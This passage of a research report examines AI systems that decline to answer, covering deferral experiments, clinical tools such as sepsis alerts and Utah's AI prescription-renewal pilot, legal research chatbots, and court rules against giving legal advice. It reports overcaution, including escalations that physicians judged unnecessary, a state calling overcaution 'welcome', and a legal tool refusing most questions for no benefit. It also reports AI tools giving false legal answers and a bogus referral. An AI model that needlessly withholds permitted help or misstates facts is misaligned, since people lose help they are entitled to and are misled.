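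Abstention also deprived participants of useful help, because all the advice was sound and the researchers withheld it at random. Over the middle four decisions, final answers were right 83% of the time with abstention and 91% without. On the last two decisions, confident people did better if the AI had sometimes abstained (87% right compared with 78%), and the others did worse (85% compared with 90%). Overall, the two groups were almost level, at 86% and 87%. A system that withheld mostly bad advice should do better than this.

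These participants were online volunteers who felt expert, so the result may not hold for doctors or financial advisers. If it does hold, a tool that abstains when it has little to add could keep professionals listening to its advice. But if a bank offered the same tool to nervous customers, they might trust it less. Average acceptance across both groups could stay the same despite this difference, so a pilot should report acceptance for each group separately.

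### When the declined cases are too alike

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a person sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, showed 226 people 150 pictures of galaxies that a deferral system had declined to classify, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. The researchers varied the share of smooth galaxies between groups, and didn't tell people the share or whether their answers were right.

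| Share of galaxies that were smooth | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth galaxies classified correctly | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Other galaxies classified correctly | 86% | about 78% | about 65% |
| All galaxies classified correctly | 65% | 75% | 66% |

People did worst on whichever kind of case they saw most. With both kinds weighted equally, the three groups were about equally accurate, and the overall difference between them was not statistically significant. But someone who sees mostly one kind makes most of their decisions about the kind they judge worst, so their overall error rate is about 35% instead of 25%.

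The rates imply that people called about 57% of galaxies smooth when 90% were, and about 39% when 10% were. They seem to have expected a fairly even split. Pesenti and colleagues compare them to a pupil who has answered "B" several times in a row on a multiple-choice test and starts to doubt the next "B". In the unbalanced groups, the longer someone had repeated an answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

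Professional screeners often make the opposite mistake and miss targets because the targets are rare. A radiologist who knows that a disease is uncommon probably doesn't expect it in half the scans, so the galaxy results may not apply directly to professional screeners.

Deferral can also make the mix of cases with and without a condition more even. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using a training set in which about 3% of images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred a tenth of all cases, those cases included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the condition was as common in the test images as in the training set, about 12 to 15 of every 100 deferred images would show a collapsed lung. A reviewer who still expected only three might dismiss some of the real cases.

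### Comparing the designs

A deployer can handle an uncertain prediction in four ways. It can withhold the prediction silently, withhold it and announce that the model has deferred, or show it with a warning, which is called selective friction. The fourth option, guided deferral, also gives the person reasons to consider.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a guided system that checks spinal scan reports for narrowing around the nerves. When its confidence is low, it gives a probability, the best reason to think the condition is present and the best reason to think it isn't. In a pilot, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 cases where the model's confidence was lowest. All 20 were more accurate with the guidance than without it.

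Participants saw the guidance only if their first answer differed from the model's, and could then change their answer. Seeing the guidance therefore also showed them that the model disagreed, and some of the improvement may have come from that alone. The guidance could not help when the person and the model made the same mistake.

None of these experiments compared all four designs on the same task:

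| Design | What the person sees about the declined case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent withholding | Nothing | 58.4% correct on wildlife photographs |
| Announced deferral | A notice that the model gave no answer | 61.9% correct on wildlife photographs, but more missed treatments in respiratory failure than without AI |
| Selective friction | The prediction and a warning | About 59% correct on wildlife photographs |
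| Guided deferral | A probability and reasons for and against | All 20 people improved on spinal reports |

Withholding an answer without telling people is the weakest option. It led to worse results on the photographs than telling them the answer had been withheld, and in a clinic it can leave staff unaware that they have a decision to make.

The choice between announced deferral and selective friction should depend on how often the withheld predictions would have been right. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, a right prediction added 5.1 points and a wrong one took away 8.7. If those effects held for other models, showing predictions without a warning would help when more than 63% of them were right, since gains and losses balance at about that rate (0.63 × 5.1 ≈ 0.37 × 8.7). The predictions for the photographs were right less often than that, and the withheld scores in the hospital experiment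 were right far less often.

Many real systems are above it. A model with a 95% confidence threshold declines cases on which it is 90% sure, and if its scores are calibrated, nine in ten of those predictions are right. Hiding these predictions loses a lot of information, so selective friction or guidance may be better for these cases. There is also a legal argument for selective friction that doesn't depend on accuracy.

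A sensible precaution is to have people record their own answer before they see the prediction, as they did in the spinal pilot. Telling them to examine the case first may not be enough. The mammogram readers were told to study the films before checking the software's marks, but they still seem to have relied on the software.

Another option is to show the prediction only when people ask for it, but they may then miss more cases. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 32% of cancers when they had to request the software's marks and 26% when the marks appeared automatically. They raised fewer false alarms when they had to ask, at 17% compared with 30%.

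### What the message should say

"The model defers to you" tells clinicians that the decision is theirs, but little else. A better message would name the unanswered question and ask for a decision on it. For example, if a tool withholds its pneumonia score, the screen could require the clinician to answer yes or no on antibiotics before moving on. That would make it harder to forget pneumonia when a high heart failure score appears beside it.

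The message should also give the share of similar declined cases in which the condition turned out to be present. A figure such as "30 in 100 of these patients have pneumonia" is harder to mistake for an all-clear than the general explanation the clinicians received. It would also correct a reviewer's expectations about the mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to tell users that the mix may be uneven. The deployer would have to calculate the figure from its own follow-up records and update it when its patients or threshold change.

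Where possible, the message should also give the cause and a next step, as Shashikumar and colleagues proposed for COMPOSER. A complete notice might read: "There is no pneumonia score because the X-ray is too blurred. About 30 in 100 patients with this notice have pneumonia. Repeat the X-ray or decide on antibiotics now." A reviewer in another department would also need a deadline.

The explanation users get for a missing answer has to match how the system works. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the AI would advise them only when its advice was highly valuable, but it withheld advice at random. Someone who believes that explanation could take silence to mean that their first answer is fine. If the system is silent because the model is likely to be wrong, users need to know that.

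Patients need different wording. Someone whose eye photograph was unusable may hear "nothing found" and go home reassured. "We could not tell whether your eyes are healthy" is clearer, and it should come with the date and place of the next examination.

None of these experiments tested messages like these, so a deployer should test its own wording before relying on it. It could give staff past cases with known diagnoses, randomly vary the message, and count missed cases separately from false alarms. For each message, it would need about 300 decisions about patients who need the treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42%. It would need more if each clinician makes several of those decisions.

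## Clinical systems that decline to answer

Hospitals and screening programmes already use systems that decline to answer for some patients, who may then have to travel, wait or pay. What happened to these patients depended heavily on who was available to take their case.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand declined to grade photographs of the retina that were too poor in quality. Beede and colleagues report that it rejected 393 of the 1,838 photographs it received in the first six months, or 21%. Assuming one photograph per eye, between 21% and 42% of patients had at least one photograph rejected, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs were rejected.

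The usual faults in the images were blur and dark areas. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, a summary for general readers, that these can hide the parts of the eye the system needs to analyze. Room lighting caused many of the faults. Without dilating drops, a patient's pupils open wide enough only in the dark, and just two of the eleven clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

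The first fallback was automatic referral to an ophthalmologist, so a rejected photograph meant a journey for the patient and often a lost day of work. Nurses at some clinics expected needless hospital trips and discouraged patients from joining the study, so the rejection rate doesn't include those patients.

The researchers then changed the fallback but not the model. An eye specialist looked at each rejected photograph alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and worry about a possible false positive, but gives no figures. The change moved part of the burden from patients to the programme, which now had to pay for a few minutes of a specialist's time. This review works only if specialists can read some of the photographs the system rejects. That seems plausible in Thailand, where clinicians and the system disagreed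 about which photographs were usable. In Monrovia, by contrast, human graders couldn't read the photographs of the one patient who turned out to need a specialist.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) later evaluated the system at a larger scale, with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4% of cases that threatened sight and correctly cleared 95.4% of the other patients. The programme referred 31.5% of all patients, a figure that combines referrals for eye disease, poor vision and ungradable photographs. A hospital planning its specialist hours would need a separate figure for each reason, because a better camera or a darker room can reduce only the referrals for ungradable photographs.

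### Eye-screening products that work without a specialist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared several products that report on diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the photograph. These products also abstain when they can't grade a photograph, but they did so less often in their main trials than the Thai system did. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) found that IDx-DR could grade 96% of participants. Staff in that trial could give dilating drops to people whose first photographs were ungradable.

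In the main trial of EyeArt, a competing product, the system could grade about 87% of eyes without dilating drops and about 97% when staff used them where needed (Ipp et al., 2021). A second attempt during the same visit therefore produced a grade for roughly four in five of the eyes the system had first declined. The drops lengthen the appointment and blur the patient's sight for a few hours, and the clinic needs somebody who is allowed to give them. That is still much less of a burden than a second appointment, which most patients may miss.

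How many miss it varies widely. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes in the United States either to an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment or to an ordinary referral. Everyone in the first group had an examination, compared with 22% in the second. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 went on to see an eye specialist. These are the attendance figures beside those from Liberia and India:

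| Place | People referred | People who attended |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 16 (64%) |
| Monrovia | 739 | 218 (29%) |
| Punjab | 159 | 23 (14%) |

The American group is very small, and people in a trial usually get more reminders than other patients. The figures also include both people with suspected disease and people with unusable photographs, and the latter may have less reason to go.

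Even so, the differences are large enough to affect where a clinic should set its threshold. With the invented costs used earlier (100 for a wrong answer, 4 for a visit and 20 for a patient who never gets a decision), the system should answer when its chance of error is below about 10% at the American attendance rate, 15% in Monrovia and 18% in Punjab. If a manufacturer fixes one threshold, it can't be right for all three places. Clinics can still change the fallback, and giving drops on the spot is probably the easiest improvement.

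### Sepsis alerts with an "indeterminate" result

COMPOSER, the sepsis model, uses a conformal test to compare each new record with its two sets of stored examples, from patients with and without sepsis. In its usual form, the test gives every record a strangeness score and calculates:

p = (stored examples at least as strange + 1) / (stored examples + 1)

Suppose a set has 99 examples and only two are at least as strange as the new record. Then p is 3%, which is below the 5% cut-off, so the record doesn't belong to that set. If it belongs to neither set, the model returns "indeterminate".

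The "indeterminate" rates given earlier are shares of time windows, and one patient contributes many. A patient whose record is indeterminate at noon may get a score at one o'clock, after a nurse enters a new blood pressure reading. So in practice, the fallback is often to wait for more data. Waiting puts almost no burden on the hospital, but it may delay treatment for a patient with sepsis.

COMPOSER is in use at two emergency departments in San Diego, where it alerts the nurse. Boussina and colleagues (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, 2024) compared 705 days before the launch with 145 days after it, using records of 6,217 patients with sepsis. After adjusting for other changes, they estimated that the alert cut deaths in hospital by 1.9 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 53 patients with sepsis, with a wide uncertainty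 range of 0.3 to 3.5 points. Staff also completed the recommended set of early treatments more often, by 5 percentage points.

This is better evidence than most hospital models have, since it measures deaths. But in a before-and-after comparison, other improvements can look like the effect of the model, and the first period included part of the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison also tests the alert as a whole, so it can't show whether an identical model that scored every record would have saved more patients or fewer. The case for the "indeterminate" label still rests on the expectation that fewer false alarms make nurses more willing to act on the remaining alerts, and on the hope that nurses don't take a missing alert to mean the patient is fine.

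### Breast screening with one reader or two

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A programme can use AI to help those readers, or to decide which scans need both of them.

The German study PRAIM took the first approach. Its software marked scans that it classified as normal with high confidence. If a radiologist was about to clear a scan that the software had classified as highly suspicious, it displayed a prompt to look again and marked the suspicious area. On the scans in between, the software displayed nothing. Two radiologists read every scan regardless, so the scans on which the software declined to answer were read as usual.

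*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one reader used AI software. The software marked about 57% of scans as normal and gave a warning on about 1.5%. Most of the rest, roughly two fifths of all scans, carried no marking.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
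|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of those in the AI group. Radiologists chose when to use the software, though, and may have used it for easier scans. The researchers adjusted for who read each scan and for the software's assessment of it, but only random assignment could rule out this bias.

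The Swedish trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women. The software scored every scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score and marks on suspicious areas. Interim results showed 44% fewer readings.

The danger of this design is that a woman whose cancer gets a low score, such as 3, loses the second reader who might have caught it. The programme would learn of a missed cancer only if it caused symptoms before her next screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted these cases in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 12% difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the new system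 was not clearly worse. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

The trial can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the image, so a programme that copied the routing but hid the marks might find fewer cancers. The trial changed when two people read a scan, but at least one person still read every scan, so it doesn't support letting software clear mammograms alone.

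Neither study required women to do anything extra when the software was unsure. The screening programme paid for the second reading, as it had before, and the women didn't have to travel or even know about it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, the company Doctronic uses an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions that a clinician first wrote. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but the state waived that rule in a 12-month agreement with Doctronic signed in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The service opened in January 2026. It covers 191 common drugs, including antidepressants and birth control, and excludes controlled substances and injections.

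A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It can stop at several points:

| What stops the renewal | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The system can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label | The patient gets an email address for technical support |
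| The database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule | A clinician licensed in Utah takes the case |
| The patient's answers conflict, fall outside guidelines or suggest a complication | A physician takes the case |
| The patient or pharmacist asks for a human | A physician takes the case |

Only the first of these leaves the patient without a clinician, and whether it happens depends more on paperwork and camera skills than on health. Drug Topics (2026) notes that requiring online access and photographs may exclude patients who use little technology. Such a patient may be out of blood pressure tablets and have nobody assigned to help.

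#### What the first results show

In May 2026, Utah released results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* lists the need for new laboratory tests as one reason for escalation. The two shares add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out people who never got past the identity and label checks.

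The physicians who reviewed these decisions worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the state has started an independent review. The published percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| Decision | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information | 65 |
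| Neither of two physicians found renewal appropriate | about 22 |
| System escalated | 280 |
| Physician agreed with escalating | 193 |
| Physician called it overcautious | 87 |

Coverage is 72%, and selective risk is between 3% and 9%, depending on whether the second physician's opinion counts. The higher figure seems safer to use. The second physician reviewed cases where the first had disagreed with the system, and usually sided with the system. If nobody also reviewed the cases where the first physician agreed, the second review could only raise the system's score.

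Both figures also depend on the questions the system asked patients. Physicians used the information it had collected to judge whether renewal was appropriate, so they could easily miss a problem that the patient never mentioned. They also knew that the system had recommended each renewal they were approving, which makes automation bias more likely.

The number of cases is small. The agreement requires review of the first 250 patients before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. If the results covered 250 requests, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals, and from sampling error alone, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 95%.

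The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after the launch, says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. That is reassuring, but 180 renewals without serious harm would still be consistent with a true rate of serious harm of up to 1.7%, and physicians were there to stop bad renewals. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Patients may be getting their medicines sooner, but the pilot has not yet shown that fewer of them miss doses.

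#### Who pays for an escalation

Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal. If the system doesn't clear a request, the patient can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The physician works for Doctronic's own telehealth service, which normally charges $39.

This is a much better fallback than a referral slip, because the patient doesn't have to travel and the company pays. But it also gives the company a reason to escalate less. If a visit costs Doctronic the $39 it charges other people and every escalated patient takes one, visits would cost an average of $10.92 per request at a 28% escalation rate, far more than the fee. Removing the escalations that physicians called overcautious would lower that to about $7.50.

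Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said its office isn't rushing to reduce it. The state's position is sensible because a system that escalates less may also approve some of the 193 requests per 1,000 that physicians thought it was right to escalate. A risk-coverage curve would show how many, which the results don't.

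The company's incentives also depend on what an error costs it. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI. Company officials told Medical Economics that the insurance is meant to hold the system to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. The state's agreement preserves every legal remedy for people the system harms. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

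Insurance of this kind normally pays only when the insured company is liable, so those terms could have left an injured patient with little compensation. Under the same terms, the company would have borne most of the cost of escalating but very little of the cost of an error, a combination that leads a deployer to answer too often. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

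#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and called for its immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner checks whether the dose, side effects and other medicines have changed and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

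The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the results and future proposals.

The second point addresses the board's concern only for the first phase. Under the agreement, physicians check renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription has gone out, and then only 5–10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ. Medical Economics describes 250 reviews for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample in the second phase. By the last phase, the main safeguard is the system's own decision to escalate, so the board's concern becomes whether the system can identify the cases it shouldn't handle.

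It probably can't for some of those cases. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent kidney test, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. If the patient doesn't mention these, the system has no information that would lower its confidence. The May memorandum concedes that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

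The office nevertheless advised against requiring full medical records, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Doctronic would instead have to recommend that patients share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and document why anyone refused. The office argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with limited information. The comparison is partly fair, but a pharmacist may know the patient, and the memorandum itself says the settings are not equivalent.

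The office also proposed different rules for different drugs. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines before each refill, and Doctronic would send the case to a physician if they answered "yes" to any of them. These patients would also need regular visits and current laboratory results. This follows Chow's rule, because wrongly renewing a blood thinner can do far more harm than wrongly renewing an allergy tablet. But in the same memorandum, the office defends the pilot by saying that its drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That defence is weaker if some of the drugs still on the list need tests before a refill.

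Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert patients' own doctors to a renewal, though it updates the pharmacy database, which those doctors can consult.

#### The position in late 2026

Opposition continued in June, when the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board urging it to press for strong safeguards. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every order in the first phase and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The original 12 months ended in late October, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

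Utah has meanwhile added two more companies to the experiment. Utah Department of Commerce material describes Legion, a second refill service, which hands a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The other company, Nolla Health, can issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians will approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, then review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the AI issues them. Doctronic's agreement requires more than twice as many advance checks, though many of Doctronic's drugs carry more risk than the creams.

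The newer pilots have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). This addresses one of the main weaknesses of the May results. Two large hospital groups, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Federal law is still a problem because a state can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne service may count as a medical device that needs FDA review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's case.

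### How the deployments compare

| System | Cases without an answer | Who takes them | Extra burden on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye screening | 21% of photographs | At first a hospital eye doctor, later a specialist who checked the photograph | A journey, unless the specialist could rule it out |
| COMPOSER | About 20% of time windows without sepsis and 8% with it | No named person | Possible delay |
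| PRAIM | Roughly two fifths of scans | The two radiologists who read every scan | None |
| Doctronic | 28% of requests that reached a decision | The company's own physicians | A video visit |

The Swedish trial doesn't fit the table, because its software scored every scan and the score decided only how many people read it.

All these systems decline to answer often enough that the fallback is a large part of the service. At a rate of 20% or more, a clinic that sees 50 patients a day has at least ten declined cases to handle daily, which is too many to treat as exceptions and leave to whoever is free.

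The breast programmes had an unusual advantage because they were already paying two radiologists to read every scan. The Swedish programme could therefore use AI to remove readings where the risk was low. The Thai clinics had no specialist on site, so every rejected photograph created work for someone new. The same rate of declining to answer can save money in one service and add to costs in another. A country with too few radiologists for double reading would have no second reading to remove if it copied the Swedish design.

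The studies of these systems also measured different things. The Swedish researchers followed women in every score group for cancers that screening had missed, so they could still find errors in cases where the system was confident. The sepsis study counted deaths but didn't isolate the effect of abstaining. Utah's results so far measure agreement with the company's physicians, who can make the same mistakes as the system. Before the state lets Doctronic renew prescriptions without advance review, it could compare hospital admissions and missed doses among patients whose requests the system approved, escalated or turned away at the label check.

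## Legal tools, courts and chatbots that decline to advise

In Utah, a patient can see a physician for free if the system won't approve their renewal. When a court clerk or chatbot declines to give legal advice, the person asking often has nobody else to ask. Greacen (2022), in *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, reports that at least one side has no lawyer in 76% of non-family civil cases in US state trial courts. Lawyers' software also sometimes gives no answer, but lawyers can look the answer up themselves.

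### Research tools for lawyers

By early 2024, legal publishers were selling chatbots that search a legal database before they write an answer. Casetext said its product would either answer from reliable sources or not answer. LexisNexis advertised linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these promises by putting 202 questions to three products. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so nobody could accuse them of picking the ones the products failed. Most were general research questions or questions about the law at a particular place or time. 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 assumed something false about the law.

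The researchers graded every reply by hand. An accurate reply was correct and its sources supported it. A false one misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support the claim. An incomplete one refused, missed the question or lacked proper citations. The last column below is worked out from the others:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | False | False, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
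| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to fewer than four in ten questions, and nearly half of those answers were false. Lexis+ AI gave more than twice as many complete answers and about the same number of false ones overall, so Ask Practical Law AI's users gained very little from its declining to answer so often.

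The reason seems to be that the product's refusals had little to do with uncertainty. It searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, while the other two products also searched cases and statutes. A tool with a small library will fail to answer easy questions that the library doesn't cover, and it can still misstate what its articles say. Justice Ginsburg joined the decision legalizing same-sex marriage, but in an earlier trial the product failed to correct a user who believed otherwise and added false details about the case.

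Answer length also affected the scores. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and the researchers counted a whole answer as false if it contained one false claim. A product could improve its score by leaving out its least certain claims, which would also give the lawyer less to check.

These rates are out of date, because the researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and language models have improved a great deal since. Even then, the rates didn't measure how often a typical lawyer got a false answer, because the test included deliberately awkward questions. A law firm choosing a product now could still use the same method if it counts refusals separately from answers that merely lack a citation. The "incomplete" column combines the two, so the 62% is an upper limit on how often Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer.

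When a legal tool declines to answer, the lawyer usually has to spend some extra time searching. A judge can reprimand a lawyer whose court filing includes a false answer from the tool. Because a reprimand is worse than extra searching, lawyers are better served by a tool that abstains readily, as long as it abstains on the right questions.

### Information but not advice

Court staff declined to answer legal questions long before chatbots existed. Clerks' offices across the United States displayed signs saying staff could not give legal advice. In *No Legal Advice From Court Personnel* (1995), Greacen argued that the phrase "legal advice" had no inherent meaning. Clerks who had to define it gave circular answers, and judges had done little better.

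Greacen, a court administrator, listed nine common questions and guessed, from experience rather than a survey, how most clerks would respond. They would tell a caller when the "answer" to a lawsuit was due, but they wouldn't explain what an answer was. They would also refuse to define "interrogatory", a written question from one side in a lawsuit to the other. But they would help a new lawyer who asked how a judge was likely to react to a request for more time. These guesses fit his wider complaint that a vague rule lets clerks help the people they like. The rule also gave clerks a polite way to get rid of difficult callers, who couldn't argue because the clerk decided what the rule meant.

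Greacen thought impartiality was a better reason for such rules than the usual one, protecting people from bad advice. In his view, a court that tells one side what to do is helping it against the other. He also thought the risk of bad advice was small in a clerk's office, since lawyers themselves ask clerks how procedures work.

Legal information is facts about the law and the legal process, while legal advice recommends what a person should do to further their own interests. Court staff can usually answer questions that begin with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", but not questions about what someone "should" do or "whether" to do it. A clerk can tell a tenant how to contest an eviction and which form to use, but can't say whether contesting it is wise or predict who will win. By 2022, 38 states and the District of Columbia had adopted policies or training based on this distinction.

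Greacen's 2022 article also recommends that staff stop using the words "legal advice", which invite an argument about their meaning, and answer a related question instead. If someone asks whether to accept a settlement or go to trial, the clerk can explain that the choice is theirs and offer a handout on preparing for a trial, without recommending either option.

Self-help lawyers in Maryland's courts give brief advice to either side, and the phone and online services avoid recording names so that conflicts of interest don't come to light. Greacen watched these sessions and thought the tactical advice helped people, but he couldn't reconcile it with a court's duty to be neutral. An even-handed service can still be unfair if only one side knows about it. But the same is true of legal information, and Maryland at least shows that a court can advise both sides instead of refusing everyone.

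### What the rule did to people without lawyers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a federal order protected many American tenants from eviction, but only if they signed a declaration and gave it to their landlord. Sudeall (2022), in *The Overreach of Limits on "Legal Advice"*, cites a survey of courts in Georgia in which 61% neither pointed tenants to the declaration nor told them about the order. Some courts thought that even mentioning it would be legal advice.

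That was a mistake under the information test, because a clerk who tells every tenant that a form exists isn't recommending that any of them use it. Sudeall argues that when the rule is unclear, staff "default to silence", partly because breaking laws on who may practise law can bring fines or even criminal charges. Those penalties are rare, but a clerk who says too little faces none, so silence is safer for the clerk even if it harms the tenant.

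Local rules can make this worse. Guidance from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, presumes that people without lawyers know the law, and bars court employees from telling them what they have to do or how to do it. Elsewhere, the help depends on who is working at the counter. The National Center for State Courts' *Safe Harbor National Scan* warns that one person may get useful guidance on procedure while another gets very little.

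A court can even break the law by failing to tell people what they need to know. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a father had been jailed over unpaid child support. Nobody had told him clearly that the case would depend on whether he could afford to pay, or given him a form on which to show it. The US Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a lawyer, but that the hearing had violated his right to due process because he had neither a lawyer nor other safeguards, such as notice and a form.

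The evidence of harm is weaker than these examples suggest. The Georgia survey shows that courts stayed silent, but not how many tenants lost their homes as a result. Some tenants would have heard about the order from the news or a charity. Sudeall says that people who can't get information from a court turn to the internet, friends and family, or even the opposing party. That is plausible, and a landlord is a poor source of advice on resisting eviction, but it doesn't show how often people turn to each source.

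There is little evidence that giving people information harms them. By 2022, courts had helped millions of people through self-help centers, and Greacen knew of no lawsuit over incorrect information from a center. But people without lawyers may not realize they were misinformed, and courts generally hold them to the rules even when a clerk gets the rules wrong.

### Chatbots that stand in for the clerk

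A chatbot on a court's website has the same duty of neutrality as a court clerk. In some ways it can meet that duty more easily, since it can give both sides the same explanation at any hour and has no personal preference for either.

In Canada, the Law Society of Saskatchewan's 2022 guidelines, which Greacen describes, let an "automated service" identify a legal issue, find the right form and help complete it, and explain how to file it. The service may not recommend what the person should do, and it must warn users to consult a licensed member of the Law Society about how the information applies to them. That warning does little for people who use the service because they can't afford a lawyer.

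Chatbots can get even referrals wrong. NBC News reported in January 2026 that Alaska's courts had been testing a chatbot for people settling a dead relative's estate, and that it told users who wanted legal help to try the alumni network of a law school in the state, although Alaska has no law school. A court should therefore write the referral itself, include a phone number that somebody answers, and have the software display it word for word.

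A harder case is prediction, which clerks can't offer. In 2015, a design document from the National Center for State Courts proposed an online portal that would show people what usually happens on each path through a case, including how often people win and how much they get. The document's author considered this information rather than advice, because the portal wouldn't recommend a path. But if 60% of tenants who contest an eviction keep their homes and 10% of those who don't contest it do, most readers will take the figures as a recommendation to contest. The figures could also mislead, because tenants with strong cases are probably more likely to contest. Courts could publish them more safely by including the reasons tenants won, so that readers can compare those cases with their own.

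### The ban on unauthorised practice

A private company's chatbot doesn't have to be neutral between the parties, so a different rule applies to it. Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, and most count giving legal advice as practicing law without defining legal advice well. Kentucky's definition covers any service "involving legal knowledge or legal advice", which would include much ordinary conversation about divorce.

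The bans weren't always so broad. An 1842 New Hampshire statute let every citizen over 21 practise law, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Sudeall writes that most early bans dealt with who could appear in court, and that states widened them during the Great Depression. Bar associations say the bans protect the public, though protecting lawyers' income is another likely motive. Sudeall finds little evidence that non-lawyers harm their customers, apart from people who pose as immigration lawyers, and notes that complaints seldom come from the public. But people who have had bad advice may not know it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the advice was good.

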